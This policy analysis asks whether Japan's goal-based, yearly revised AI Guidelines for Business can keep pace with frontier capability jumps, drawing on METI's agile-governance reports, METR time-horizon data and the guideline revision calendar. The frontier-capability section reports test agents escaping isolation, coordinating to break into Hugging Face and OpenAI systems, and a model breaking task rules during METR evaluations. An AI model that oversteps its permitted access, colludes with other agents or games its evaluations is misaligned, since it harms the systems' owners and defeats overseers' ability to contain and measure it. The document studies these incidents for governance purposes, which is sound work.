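# Can Goal-Based, Frequently Revised Guidelines Keep Pace with Jumps in Frontier AI Capability?

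## What goal-based agile guidelines are and what keeping pace would mean

Governments steer artificial intelligence (AI) partly through statutes and partly through guidelines, which are published documents in which a ministry or agency sets out what it expects of companies without attaching a penalty. Japan and Singapore have relied heavily on guidelines for AI. Theirs mostly describe results, such as safety or fairness, leave companies to decide how to achieve them, and come out in new versions as the technology changes. Officials often call such a guideline a living document, meaning that when they published it, they said they intended to revise it regularly.

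Supporters of agile guidelines hold that a government can adapt them much faster than it can pass laws. Critics answer that when AI systems gain abilities suddenly, even guidelines arrive too late or with no means of enforcement. The dispute is mostly about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day, and about capability jumps, which are gains much larger or earlier than the preceding trend implied. Dates can help settle it by showing when an ability appeared, when a government responded, when companies changed their practices, and when anybody could have forced them to. The terms "goal-based", "soft" and "agile" need defining first, because people often use them as if they were one idea.

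### Goals, instructions and force

A goal-based rule states an outcome and leaves the means to the people it addresses. Some writers call such rules performance-based or principles-based. California's "basic speed law", for example, forbids driving faster than is reasonable given the weather, the traffic and the state of the road. A 30 mph limit instead prescribes the conduct itself.

Both of these are hard law, meaning statutes and regulations that a state can enforce, so a police officer can write a ticket under either. A yellow sign recommending 25 mph before a sharp bend is soft law, a term that covers guidelines, codes and commitments that state expectations but carry no legal penalty of their own. The sign is as precise as the speed limit, but a driver who takes the bend safely at 30 owes no fine. A village noticeboard that reads "Please drive carefully" is both soft and goal-based.

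So goals and instructions can each be hard or soft. A soft instruction can also gain force from a hard goal. After a crash, for example, a court may well look at the 25 on the yellow sign when it decides whether 40 was reasonable.

Japanese product-safety law works much like this. The statutes on gas and electrical appliances once relied on standards that fixed the size, shape and materials of each item, as the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) recounted in *Governance Innovation* (2020). The government replaced these with binding performance requirements. To check whether a kettle meets them, a manufacturer can consult detailed industrial standards, which the private sector writes and the government checks. The performance requirements are therefore binding and the detailed standards advisory, whereas most arguments about AI assume the opposite.

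### Why rules fall behind

Legal scholars call the gap between the speed of technology and the speed of law the pacing problem. The phrase is the subtitle of *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (2011), a collection edited by Gary Marchant and colleagues. The gap exists partly because a statute preserves the assumptions of the year it was passed. In 1958, when scientists thought carcinogens were rare, the US Congress banned any food additive found to cause cancer in people or animals. Evidence soon suggested that about half of all chemicals could cause some cancer in animals at very high doses. Regulators tried to exempt trivial risks, but the courts refused to let them. Congress finally relaxed the ban in 1996, but only for pesticide residues.

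The institutions have also slowed down. A legislature tends to take up a subject briefly, often after a disaster, then leave it alone for years. Agencies must assemble more and more analysis before they can issue a rule. Courts follow precedent and move slowly. When a US appeals court ruled in 2001 on Microsoft's conduct from six years earlier, the judges remarked that six years "seems like an eternity in the computer industry".

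Even a legislature that could act overnight would face a dilemma that David Collingridge described in *The social control of technology* (1980). Early in the life of a technology, nobody knows enough about its harms to say what to control. "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen," Collingridge wrote. By the time the harms are plain, the economy depends so heavily on the technology that changing it is expensive. The early ignorance is hard to remedy through study alone. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, explains that the effects appear only after people have built a technology into products and used them on a large scale.

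Collingridge advised keeping decisions reversible, correctable and flexible instead of trying to predict better. A living document follows only half of that advice, because it keeps the guideline correctable, whereas Collingridge wanted to keep the technology correctable. A ministry may be able to rewrite a guideline in a month, but that doesn't recall a model that thousands of people have already downloaded.

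METI approached the same problem as a regulator. In 2019 it set up a study group of lawyers, economists and business people to examine governance in "Society 5.0", the Japanese government's name for a society that closely joins digital systems to the physical world. The group's 2020 report listed four conditions under which the old way of regulating had worked: society changed slowly, people gathered the data, people made the decisions, and business stayed inside national borders. METI argued that digital technology undermines all four. A legislature cannot specify conduct in advance if it cannot tell where the risks will lie. An inspector who visits once a year learns little about software that changes every week. When a learning system causes an accident, a prosecutor may find no particular person to blame.

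One of its examples is a Japanese law that required plants handling high-pressure gas to shut down every year for a safety inspection, even after sensors could monitor the equipment continuously. Since 2017, operators with such sensors and good risk management may run for up to eight years without stopping. Another example is a statute that capped credit-card lending using a formula based on income and household size, while lenders were learning to judge borrowers from their purchase histories. In both cases, an old rule held back a newer and possibly better method. The fear about frontier AI is mostly the opposite, that existing rules will be too weak for a more dangerous system, so the gas-plant example is not much of a guide to that problem.

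Two further reasons apply more directly to AI. The first is that companies know far more about their own systems than any ministry does, so a government that writes the rules alone lacks much of the information it needs. The second is specific to Japan. Noriyuki Yanagawa, the University of Tokyo economist who chaired the group, wrote in his preface that revising laws there takes time, possibly because of a strong wish never to make a mistake in them.

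Law has long lagged behind technology. METI's 2022 report notes that Germany had a petrol car in 1886 but no traffic law until 1909. Few people owned a car in those years, so the delay presumably did less harm than the same delay would do now.

### The double loop

METI's first remedy was for statutes to set goals and leave the methods to companies, since aims such as safety, privacy and fair competition change little even when technology changes a lot. METI acknowledged that this gives officials wide discretion, so a company may not know what they will count as a breach. It also acknowledged that firms without expert staff struggle to show that they have met the goal, and that some companies will do too much and others too little. It therefore wanted non-binding guidelines and standards to show engineers how to meet the statutory goals. Companies, users, academics and auditors would write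 these together, with the government chairing the discussion.

METI conceded that frequently revised guidelines make things more predictable for companies but "will not fundamentally solve the problem" of keeping up with technology. The 2021 report repeats the point almost word for word. A broad goal may cover a new technology from the first day, as the basic speed law covered electric cars, but guidance on how to reach that goal has to be specific to be useful, and specific guidance goes out of date. METI also warned that guidelines could hinder innovation if officials enforced them as though they were law.

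If even the guidance becomes outdated, someone has to keep reviewing the whole arrangement. METI named this idea agile governance in *Governance Innovation Ver. 2* (2021). The word "agile" comes from agile software development, in which programmers build and test in short rounds instead of fixing the full specification at the start. Agile governance means working with the people affected to continually revise goals, rules and systems, a process METI drew as two loops.

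In the inner loop, an organisation designs a system, puts it into operation, evaluates whether it is meeting its goals, and revises the design if not. The system includes technology, rules and the organisation of staff. This loop is the plan-do-check-act cycle familiar to managers. In the outer loop, the organisation keeps analysing outside conditions and risks, asks whether its goals are still right, and resets them if not, before any new design begins. Throughout both loops, it has to explain to outsiders what it is doing and how well that is working.

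METI's example of an online marketplace shows why the second loop matters. Suppose one of the marketplace's goals is to settle disputes quickly and fairly, and it opens an online complaints desk. If complaints drag on for weeks, the company can fix the problem within the inner loop by redesigning the desk. Now suppose sellers start using AI to fake customer reviews. Few buyers complain, because few can tell the reviews are fake. The desk keeps meeting its target while harm that the target doesn't measure grows, and the company would find that harm only by re-examining its conditions and goals. A capability jump usually causes this second kind of problem. A ministry that publishes a new edition every spring can still miss the jump if it only checks progress against last year's goals.

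When METI compared the governance loops with software development, where a round takes one week to one month, it said only that governance cycles may take longer. Audrey Tang, then Taiwan's digital minister, suggested specific timescales at a roundtable with the Japanese side in October 2021, recorded on the transcript site SayIt. Tang thought that the inner loop should run almost daily, or even hourly, and that goal-setting should take far longer, on the scale of generations. One of the Japanese participants remarked that Japan changes its regulations much more slowly than Taiwan does. Tang's long outer loop suits deep values, which METI also expected to change slowly, but it suits risk analysis rather badly if the risks can change within a few months.

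Companies, government and citizens also take on new roles under the model. Companies, which used to take rules from the state, help write them, monitor themselves and explain publicly how they reach the goals, a duty METI calls "comply and explain". The government convenes the discussion and designs incentives. Citizens and communities judge the results and give feedback as users, voters and reviewers. These duties are demanding for companies, and METI did not propose to rely on their goodwill alone. METI's third report, *Agile Governance Update* (2022), sketches a system of sanctions for accidents. A company would face strict liability (liability without proof of fault). If it could not have foreseen the accident, prosecutors would hold off as long as it shared information, cooperated with investigators and promised improvements. A company that refused to do so would face heavy fines and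 could lose its certification.

Agile governance as METI designed it is therefore wider than soft law. It includes binding goals, and METI also accepted detailed binding rules for activities with an extremely high risk of accident, such as nuclear power. A government that publishes a guideline and revises it every year has adopted only one part of the design. METI had in mind AI for credit scoring, medical imaging and self-driving vehicles, and its third report appeared in August 2022, about three months before ChatGPT. The ideas have lasted, however, and Oberlaender, in *Japan's Developing Agile Governance* (2026), reads METI's reports as groundwork for the AI law that Japan passed in 2025.

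### The four intervals

"Keeping pace" can mean several things, and a government may manage one of them and fail at another. Four intervals keep them apart.

| Interval | Runs from | Runs to |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | the day an ability becomes public, through a release or a published test | the day the responsible authority acknowledges it in an official document or act |
| Text lag | the same starting day | publication of a revised rule or guideline |
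| Uptake lag | publication of the revised text | the day the companies it addresses act on it |
| Gaining the power to compel | the same starting day as noticing | the day an authority can legally demand information or action from a company that refuses |

Text lag includes the time a government takes to notice a change in the technology. Text lag and uptake lag together make up the regulatory lag, the time between that change and an effective change in how the government governs the technology. Suppose an ability appears in January, a ministry first mentions it in April, a revised guideline comes out in October, and companies change their testing the following March. The text lag is nine months, the uptake lag five, and the regulatory lag fourteen. If another jump arrives after eight months, companies will be acting in March on advice about a system that a newer one overtook in September.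 A regime keeps pace when its regulatory lag is shorter than the time between jumps. Regulatory lag doesn't include the time a government takes to gain the power to compel companies, which it may never gain.

The intervals can vary independently because they depend on different people. How soon a ministry notices a jump depends on who holds the information, and with frontier AI that is the developer, often months before release. A ministry that cannot demand test results may learn of a jump from the company's own announcement, no matter how quickly it can draft guidelines. Text lag depends on procedure. A guideline needs no vote in parliament, which is the main advantage of soft law. If a goal is broad enough, it may need no revision, so the text lag is zero and keeping pace depends entirely on uptake.

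Uptake depends on the companies, and its date is the hardest of the four to establish. In a 2018 survey cited by METI, 28 percent of responding companies said they were complying only formally with Japan's Corporate Governance Code, a soft code for listed firms, and had yet to carry out some of the measures in substance. Measuring uptake by those companies' declarations would have given a lag close to zero. Observing companies' conduct can also mislead, because a guideline they helped write may describe what they already do. Their conduct is then no evidence that the guideline changed anything.

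The power to compel usually needs a statute, so governments that start with guidelines tend to add it last. It may also get harder to use as the rules get more flexible. METI expected hard law and court review to become difficult to apply where goals and procedures keep changing. A statute can take years to pass, but it can then remain useful through repeated jumps in capability, since a power to demand documents does not go out of date when models improve. Tang told the roundtable that Taiwan gets some of the benefits of both statutes and flexible rules by having its statutes leave particular points to regulations, which officials can revise without going back to parliament.

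## How frontier AI capabilities jumped between 2024 and 2026

In the fourteen months from July 2025 to September 2026, the best score on one of the hardest mathematics tests for AI rose from about 5 percent to 97.6 percent. The government in the example above takes just as long to respond to a new ability, though fourteen months may seem reasonably quick.

### What the tests ask

The test is Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of 48 research-level problems that the research group Epoch AI runs. Each problem has a definite answer that a computer can check, and the score is the share of problems solved. Models may search the web and run code. OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro solved six problems, or 13 percent, in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, a round of tests in late 2025. By the following spring GPT-5.4 Pro had reached 38 percent, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. The 97.6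 percent belongs to GPT-6 Astra, on a revised version of the tier; the software company Vellum reproduces the figure from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. Epoch then declared the tier saturated, as QbitAI (2026) reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*

OpenAI's access to FrontierMath problems probably doesn't explain the rise in scores up to GPT-5.4 Pro. OpenAI paid for the benchmark and holds 28 of the 48 problems with their solutions, but GPT-5.4 Pro scored higher on the 20 problems that Epoch had withheld (55 percent) than on those 28 (25 percent).

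AI does well on problems with checkable answers, but most paid work is messier. The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents freelance projects that human professionals have already been paid to complete. Judges compare the agent's work with the professional's, and the score is the share of projects on which the agent's work is at least as good. In October 2025, when *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) introduced the test, the best agent scored 2.5 percent. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3 percent, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. The three other models with scores in the same table got between 17.9 and 21.3 percent.

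Both scores stop at 100, so neither can show growth for long. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced a measure with no fixed ceiling. METR pays skilled people to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and times them. It then runs an AI agent six times on each task and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from how long people took. The task length at which the curve crosses 50 percent is the model's time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the horizon measures how hard the tasks are, and that an agent usually finishes them several times faster than a person would. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it succeeded on every run for a third, failed on every run for another third,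 and had mixed results on the rest.

The horizon's doubling time matters most for timing government action. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) calculated this doubling time for three periods up to August 2025. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out on 20 November 2026 and added much longer tasks. Faisal (2026) gives its doubling time as roughly 3.6 months in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*.

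| Period | Doubling time | Growth in a year | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-run trend to 2025 | about 210 days | 3.3-fold | ryan_greenblatt |
| 2024 | about 185 days | 3.9-fold | ryan_greenblatt |
| January to August 2025 | about 135 days | 6.5-fold | ryan_greenblatt |
| Update of November 2026 | about 110 days | 10-fold | Faisal |

Estimates of how fast time horizons double are more reliable than estimates of the horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) re-ran the analysis while allowing for errors in the estimates of how long tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variant, but a systematic error in the human times could change a model's horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Cheating adds to the uncertainty. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model broke the rules of the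 tasks more often than any earlier public model. R&D World reported that its horizon was 11.3 hours if those runs counted as failures, 71 hours if they were excluded, and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement.

### Telling a jump from fast growth

With only two measurements, a rise from 5 to 97.6 percent could be either a jump or fast growth. Analysts can tell which by extending the earlier trend to the date of the new result and measuring the gap between the expected and actual values. For a quantity that doubles regularly, the expected value is the starting value multiplied by 2 to the power of (time elapsed ÷ doubling time). The gap can then be stated in doublings or as how much earlier the result came than the trend predicted.

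Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two and a half months later, in early 2026, had a horizon of about twelve hours, according to Cotra (2026) in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. At the old doubling time of seven months, the horizon would have grown to 5 × 2^(2.5/7), or 6.4 hours. Twelve hours is 0.9 doublings above that, so the model reached that level about six months ahead of the trend.

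Whether that is a clear jump depends on which trend is used. If the doubling time had already fallen to three and a half months, the trend gives 8.2 hours, and Opus 4.6 was only about two months early. The measurement was also very uncertain because METR had few tasks that long. Its 95 percent confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so the true figure could have been anywhere from slightly below the old trend to more than three doublings above it.

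Later models seem to fit the faster trend. Starting from five hours in late 2025 and doubling every 3.6 months, the horizon would reach forty hours in autumn 2026. According to Faisal, recent models including GPT-6 Astra could by then finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The match is rough because METR had changed its tasks in the meantime, but Opus 4.6 now looks like an early point on a steeper line. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis from early 2026, predicted that the pace would slow in 2026 or 2027, but the November figure shows no slowdown yet.

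The evidence for a jump is better in a narrower skill. Most recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, but researchers can also test them without that step. Using data up to April 2026, one group predicted that the time horizon for such unaided answers would pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. The same group then tested GPT-6 Astra, and *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts its time horizon at probably 15 to 40 minutes. If the middle of that range is right, a level expected around 2029 or 2030 arrived in September 2026, about three years early. The paper also gives a wider range that starts at 8 minutes, which would still be ahead of the forecast.

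### Whether the trend broke in 2026

The sharpest change in trend so far appears in data from OpenAI, which published figures for how well 13 of its models predict unseen computer code after pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fits two straight lines to these figures. In that fit, prediction error fell slowly from 2022 and about seven times faster from February 2026.

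In *gw's Shortform*, LessWrong commentator gw (2026) offered a mundane explanation for the jump. OpenAI had failed for two years to scale up pretraining, and when it solved the problem, two years of accumulated research took effect at once. On this account, the jump is real but comes from a backlog, so nobody should expect the new rate of progress to last. A ministry would have had to deal with the resulting models either way.

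The break does not appear in broader measures either. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, stayed on trend, as did a similar index from METR. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes METR's tentative explanation for the gap between pretraining error and capability scores: models differ in how much they gain from producing longer output. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, stresses in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining error takes no account of reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, points to two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, with nearly the same pretraining error but capability scores of 127 and 149.

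Anthropic's models did improve faster on such an index. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR examined whether AI was accelerating the company's research. It estimated that the models' scores had risen 1.9 times faster since October 2025, a figure EconoTimes reported in *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). METR thought AI had probably driven much of the gain but had no decisive evidence, and Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found informative.

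The blogger nostalgebraist observed in late 2026, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, that the pace of progress in OpenAI's models had similarly doubled in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. Anthropic may simply have had the same one-off speed-up a year later. If so, the industry didn't accelerate twice, but it would have seemed to to an official following whichever company was ahead.

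Google DeepMind reported steadier progress. *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (Decrypt, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the company said its internal capability index had risen at a constant rate. Its newest model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment. *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026) reports that the following month Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains, a claim that is hard to reconcile with the October statement.

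According to an older argument, some jumps come from the scoring. Around 2022, researchers reported abilities that small models lacked and larger ones suddenly had. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) showed in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of these came from all-or-nothing scoring. For example, if a model's accuracy on each digit of a ten-digit sum rises from 80 to 95 percent, its chance of getting the whole answer right rises from 11 to 60 percent. The same improvement looks gradual when each digit is scored separately.

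A version of this objection applies to FrontierMath, because its problems are of similar difficulty and a model that reaches that level will solve many of them at about the same time. Comparing odds (problems solved for each one missed) partly corrects for this. Between July 2025 and spring 2026, the best score rose from 5 to 38 percent, which is about a twelvefold rise in odds. Claude Fable 5, released in June, scored 87.8 percent, which is about another twelvefold rise. The second rise took far less time, so the speed-up doesn't seem to come only from the percentage scale, though Epoch revised the problems in between. Lewis (2026) makes an argument in *General capability* that would apply to odds as well, which is that no measure of AI capability has equal units, so a benchmark can show that one model is better than another but not by how much.

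Others doubt that the tests are a good measure of ordinary work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared METR-style estimates with OpenAI's and Google's data on how AI performs inside those companies. He put the leading model's benchmark horizon in September at 26.7 hours at an 80 percent success rate, about 133 times OpenAI's internal figure of roughly 12 minutes. He also found that the internal figure was growing much more slowly. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of six models met Epoch's standard for its own employees. These results are a good reason not to read a forty-hour horizon as a week of an employee's work. They are less relevant to hacking, where success is usually easy to check.

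There is strong evidence that capabilities have grown faster since 2024, but less consistent evidence that individual models have jumped above the new trend. A guideline can fall behind in either case. Even if every model is exactly on the trend, when task length grows tenfold in a year, models can handle tasks ten times longer just before an annual revision than they could when the previous edition came out.

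### How smooth progress crosses a threshold

The arithmetic that Schaeffer and colleagues used against apparent jumps also explains how real harm can arrive abruptly. A break-in that needs twenty successful steps harms the victim only if every step succeeds. An agent that completes each step 90 percent of the time gets through all twenty in 12 percent of attempts. At 95 percent reliability per step, that rises to 36 percent, and at 99 percent, to 82 percent. These figures are only illustrative, because real agents can retry a failed step, but a modest, predictable gain in reliability can make a rare success routine.

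Models can become dangerous sooner when attackers can use software to repeat an attempt many times. If each attempt has a 1 percent chance of success, a hundred independent attempts have a 63 percent chance of at least one success. METR's 50 percent horizon would be a poor early indicator of this risk.

Releases also create jumps, because a model may improve week by week inside a company while the public gets all the improvements at once, at launch. A ministry that sees only released models will see jumps even if the developer saw none.

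### The events governments reacted to

The first change was that agents became reliable enough to sell. In January 2025 OpenAI released Operator, an agent that could use a web browser, to its subscribers, and in May Anthropic made its programming agent Claude Code generally available. Measurements show no leap in capability when these products arrived. In August, ryan_greenblatt looked back over that year and found that progress had been somewhat faster than before, without any very large jumps.

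The jump with Claude Mythos was more abrupt. Anthropic unveiled a preview of the model in spring 2026, and its ability to find and exploit weaknesses in software alarmed several governments. On 8 May METR added an early version to its chart and warned that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. The best available measure had therefore reached its limit at about the time officials most needed it. METR also says that an evaluation typically takes at least one to two weeks and that it does not evaluate some models.

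It is still unclear whether Mythos was a jump. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart of Anthropic's scores and found that a one-off leap followed by a steeper slope fitted well. METR's analysis is evidence against a leap alone. The public first got access to a model of this class in June, when Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5. *Behold Mythos!* describes it as a restricted version of Claude Mythos 5, with misuse filters that Mythos 5 lacked. Anthropic suspended access to both models within days, on a US government order, and restored it on 1 July.

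During the summer, models undergoing cybersecurity tests entered real systems. In July, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, METR (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had been communicating, and that some 700 joined the attack. On 19 July, other agents gained unauthorised access to OpenAI's own research computers. Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which Claude models had entered outside systems, and Meta and Google confirmed cases of their own.

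Gebru and Bender (2026), in *「超知能」近づく？*, argue that these incidents show poor security rather than a leap in ability, and that talk of runaway models shifts the blame from companies to their products. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) partly supports their argument. The company wrote that a configuration error had connected its tests to the internet, but it also judged that the models had behaved recklessly, discounting evidence that their surroundings were real. The incidents probably could not have happened without poor containment, but poor containment would have mattered much less if the models had been unable to break into anything.

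The companies knew of these events before any ministry could, and they chose when to announce them. OpenAI had built a new evaluation in response to the Hugging Face break-in by September, about two months later, when it launched GPT-6 Astra.

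## Japan's AI Guidelines for Business and their revisions

METI and the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (MIC) published Japan's main AI guideline, the AI Guidelines for Business, in April 2024 and have revised it three times since. It had included a definition of an AI agent for less than four months when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. The ministries also put most of their committee papers online, so anyone can follow a subject from the first request for new text to the finished advice.

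### Three guidelines become one

Japanese officials were setting goals for AI well before ChatGPT. MIC issued guidelines for AI research and development in July 2017, according to the timeline in MIC and METI's *Outline of "AI Guidelines for Business Ver1.1"* (2025). The Cabinet Office published the Social Principles of Human-Centric AI in March 2019, and MIC added guidelines for using AI that August. METI's guidelines, which reached version 1.1 in January 2022, set action goals for companies and illustrated them with invented examples.

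By then a company that both built and used AI had three guidelines from two ministries to read. The ministries merged the three texts in response to a provisional list of issues that the government's AI Strategy Council published in May 2023, according to their outline of version 1.0, *AI事業者ガイドライン（第1.0版） 概要* (2024). They released a draft in December and took public comments from 20 January to 19 February 2024. MIC had planned to publish in March, according to its outline of the draft, *AI事業者ガイドライン案 概要* (2024). Version 1.0 came out on 19 April, eleven months after the council's list and almost seventeen months after ChatGPT's release.

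### Goals in front, methods behind

The guidelines have a main part and an annex. MIC and METI's *Outline of "AI Guidelines for Business Ver1.2"* (2026) describes the main part as the "why" and the "what", and the annex as the "how".

The "why" consists of three values: dignity, diversity and inclusion, and sustainability. The "what" consists of ten principles. Each company should pursue seven itself: human-centredness, safety, fairness, privacy, security, transparency and accountability. Companies should pursue the other three (education, fair competition and innovation) together with the rest of society. The guidelines cover developers, which build AI; providers, which put it into products and services; and business users. They do not cover people who use AI privately or suppliers of data.

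Most of the principles are non-binding, goal-based rules. On security, for example, companies should "take reasonable measures based on the technological level at the time". This wording will apply to future models without revision, but it gives engineers very little guidance. A member of METI's expert panel made this complaint in March 2026, according to the panel's minutes. The member said that AI can keep running without human involvement, so the ministries should name concrete measures such as sandboxing (confining software to a sealed environment).

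The annex contains the concrete measures. It explains the principles separately for developers, providers and users, lists risks, describes what named companies have done, and supplies checklists. This is the part that goes out of date when AI changes, and the ministries have done most of their rewriting there.

The guidelines cover frontier AI in separate passages on "advanced AI systems", meaning the most advanced ones, including cutting-edge foundation models (large models that developers adapt to many uses). These passages are based on principles and a code of conduct that the G7 countries agreed in 2023 in the Hiroshima AI Process, so Japan can't easily rewrite them alone. Companies can report voluntarily on how they follow the code. By March 2026, 25 organisations were doing so, according to MIC's *令和７年度の活動について* (2026), a secretariat paper on the year's work.

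### The yearly route

Nagano (2025), a METI official, told companies in *AIガバナンス関連施策の最新動向* that the ministries update the guidelines about once or twice a year, with no fixed frequency. In practice, the two main revisions have come out in the last days of March, when the Japanese fiscal year ends.

Each ministry has its own panel of academics, lawyers, company staff and consumer representatives. MIC's governance panel reports to a parent council, which approves the final text. For version 1.2, the council and the panel settled the year's agenda by email between 30 September and 3 October 2025, according to MIC's minutes (2025). Panel members submitted comments from 15 to 31 October. MIC's panel met on 2 December and 16 February, METI's panel met on 5 March, and MIC's panel and council met together on 12 March. The ministries published version 1.2 on 31 March. The secretariat's schedule for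 MIC's side shows two rounds of comments from members and none from the public.

This calendar largely determines the text lag. A new kind of AI that appeared in mid-October 2025 could get into the guideline in five and a half months. One that appeared in mid-November, after the comment round had closed, might have to wait until the end of March 2027, more than sixteen months. The cut-off isn't absolute. On 5 March 2026 a METI panel member asked for advice on proving that a model is genuine, and a week later the ministries presented text advising developers to check a model's authenticity, though the secretariat may already have drafted that passage.

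A mid-year update could shorten the longest waits. The ministries made one in November 2024, but in 2025 they chose to put everything into the March edition instead. They began work on one part of the 2027 edition earlier, in August 2026, by setting up a working group whose terms of reference limit it to reviewing the annex's ten pages on risks.

Who sits on MIC's panel also affects how early it can learn of a change. The 2025 list includes staff from Google, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business, IBM and Meta's Japanese subsidiary, but nobody from OpenAI or Anthropic, even though those two companies' agents are the reason the subject had to be put on the agenda.

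### What each edition changed

| Version | Published | New substance | Clarification and upkeep |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 April 2024 | One guideline in place of three; G7 text on advanced AI | Terms brought into line with Japanese and foreign principles |
| 1.01 | 22 November 2024 | | Routine update to the state of affairs at that date |
| 1.1 | 28 March 2025 | More risks, sorted by type; advice on contracts and newer uses of generative AI | Meaning of "bias" and "transparency"; recent laws and reports |
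| 1.2 | 31 March 2026 | AI agents and physical AI: definitions, risks, precautions | Meaning of "learning", "inference" and "data"; who counts as a developer |
| Next edition | Planned for late March 2027 | Safeguards for agents, set out for each kind of company | Shorter introduction; company examples moved to a separate volume |

*AI事業者ガイドラインの令和６年度更新内容* (2025) lists the changes in version 1.1. The ministries added risks, including excessive dependence on AI, job losses and the concentration of data and profits in a few hands. They divided all the risks into technical and social ones, and matched them with the principles and with examples of countermeasures. They added material on contracts because some companies were hesitating to adopt AI, or giving up on it, without a clear standard for who is liable after an accident. They also added advice on AI that handles images and sound as well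 as text, on writing code with AI, and on retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model looks things up in a database before answering.

*AI事業者ガイドラインの令和７年度更新内容* (2026), the slides for version 1.2, describes many changes that are tidying. For example, "learning" now means setting a model's parameters, so a company that only gives a model reference documents is not training it. The ministries moved "discriminatory output" from the technical risks to the ethical and legal ones, because whether an output discriminates is partly a legal and moral judgement. They also added a note that hallucination, in which a model generates false information, can have benefits.

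Some changes that the ministries classed as clarifications affect who has to act. A company that fine-tunes a model (trains it further for a purpose) and then sells a service built on it now counts as both developer and provider, and should follow the advice for both. Developers are responsible for further training to align a model with human intentions, while providers are responsible for setting up guardrails around the model and designing safe prompts. Before this change, a provider could reasonably have thought that it was not responsible for alignment.

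### AI agents through the versions

A careful reader of version 1.1 could already have inferred some rules for agents. Under safety, companies were to prevent harm from uses outside a system's intended purpose, as far as they could control them. Under fairness, they were to consider "timely human interventions" instead of leaving decisions to AI alone. A company might have concluded that an agent should get human approval before moving money. But the ministries wrote the passage on human intervention to prevent unfair results, so someone worried about an agent deleting files would have been unlikely to look for it under fairness.

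While the ministries were preparing version 1.1, panel members asked for text on agents as the latest development, and the ministries promised some in their slides of March 2025. The same slides list agents among the benefits of generative AI, but the precautions concern images and sound, retrieval, and program code. The ministries therefore encouraged companies to consider agents a year before advising them on how to control agents.

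In version 1.2, the ministries defined an AI agent as an AI system that senses its environment and acts autonomously to achieve a particular goal. The definition is broad enough to cover some robot vacuum cleaners, although robots also fall under a separate definition of physical AI. The ministries warned that agents may do things nobody intended, may be harder to control because of their complexity, and may send internal data outside the company. They also warned that agents give attackers more ways in, because they take in information from more sources and connect to more outside systems.

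Their advice differed by type of company:

- Developers should limit the data an agent handles to what it needs. They should also remember that when a language model gives reasons for a decision, it is producing a plausible account and not a description of how it reached the decision, so those reasons are a poor basis for an audit.
- Providers should restrict the tools and systems an agent can connect to, give it only the permissions it needs, and build in points where a person decides.
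- Business users should regularly check the record of what an agent has done, and have a person make the decision where an output could cause serious harm.

These are sensible precautions, and several bear directly on the summer's break-ins. But the ministries deliberately put off defining "agentic AI" and covering it more fully until later years because the technology was still changing. MIC's *AI事業者ガイドライン更新に向けた論点* (2025) describes the term as meaning arrangements in which several agents work together. For the time being, the ministries gave it only a footnote and a remark that it might amplify risks. Four months later, agents working together attacked Hugging Face. Fuller treatment in a Japanese guideline would probably not have changed how OpenAI ran its tests, but it could have helped Japanese companies that were starting to use agents in groups. The earliest it can now appear is March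 2027, about eight months after the attack.

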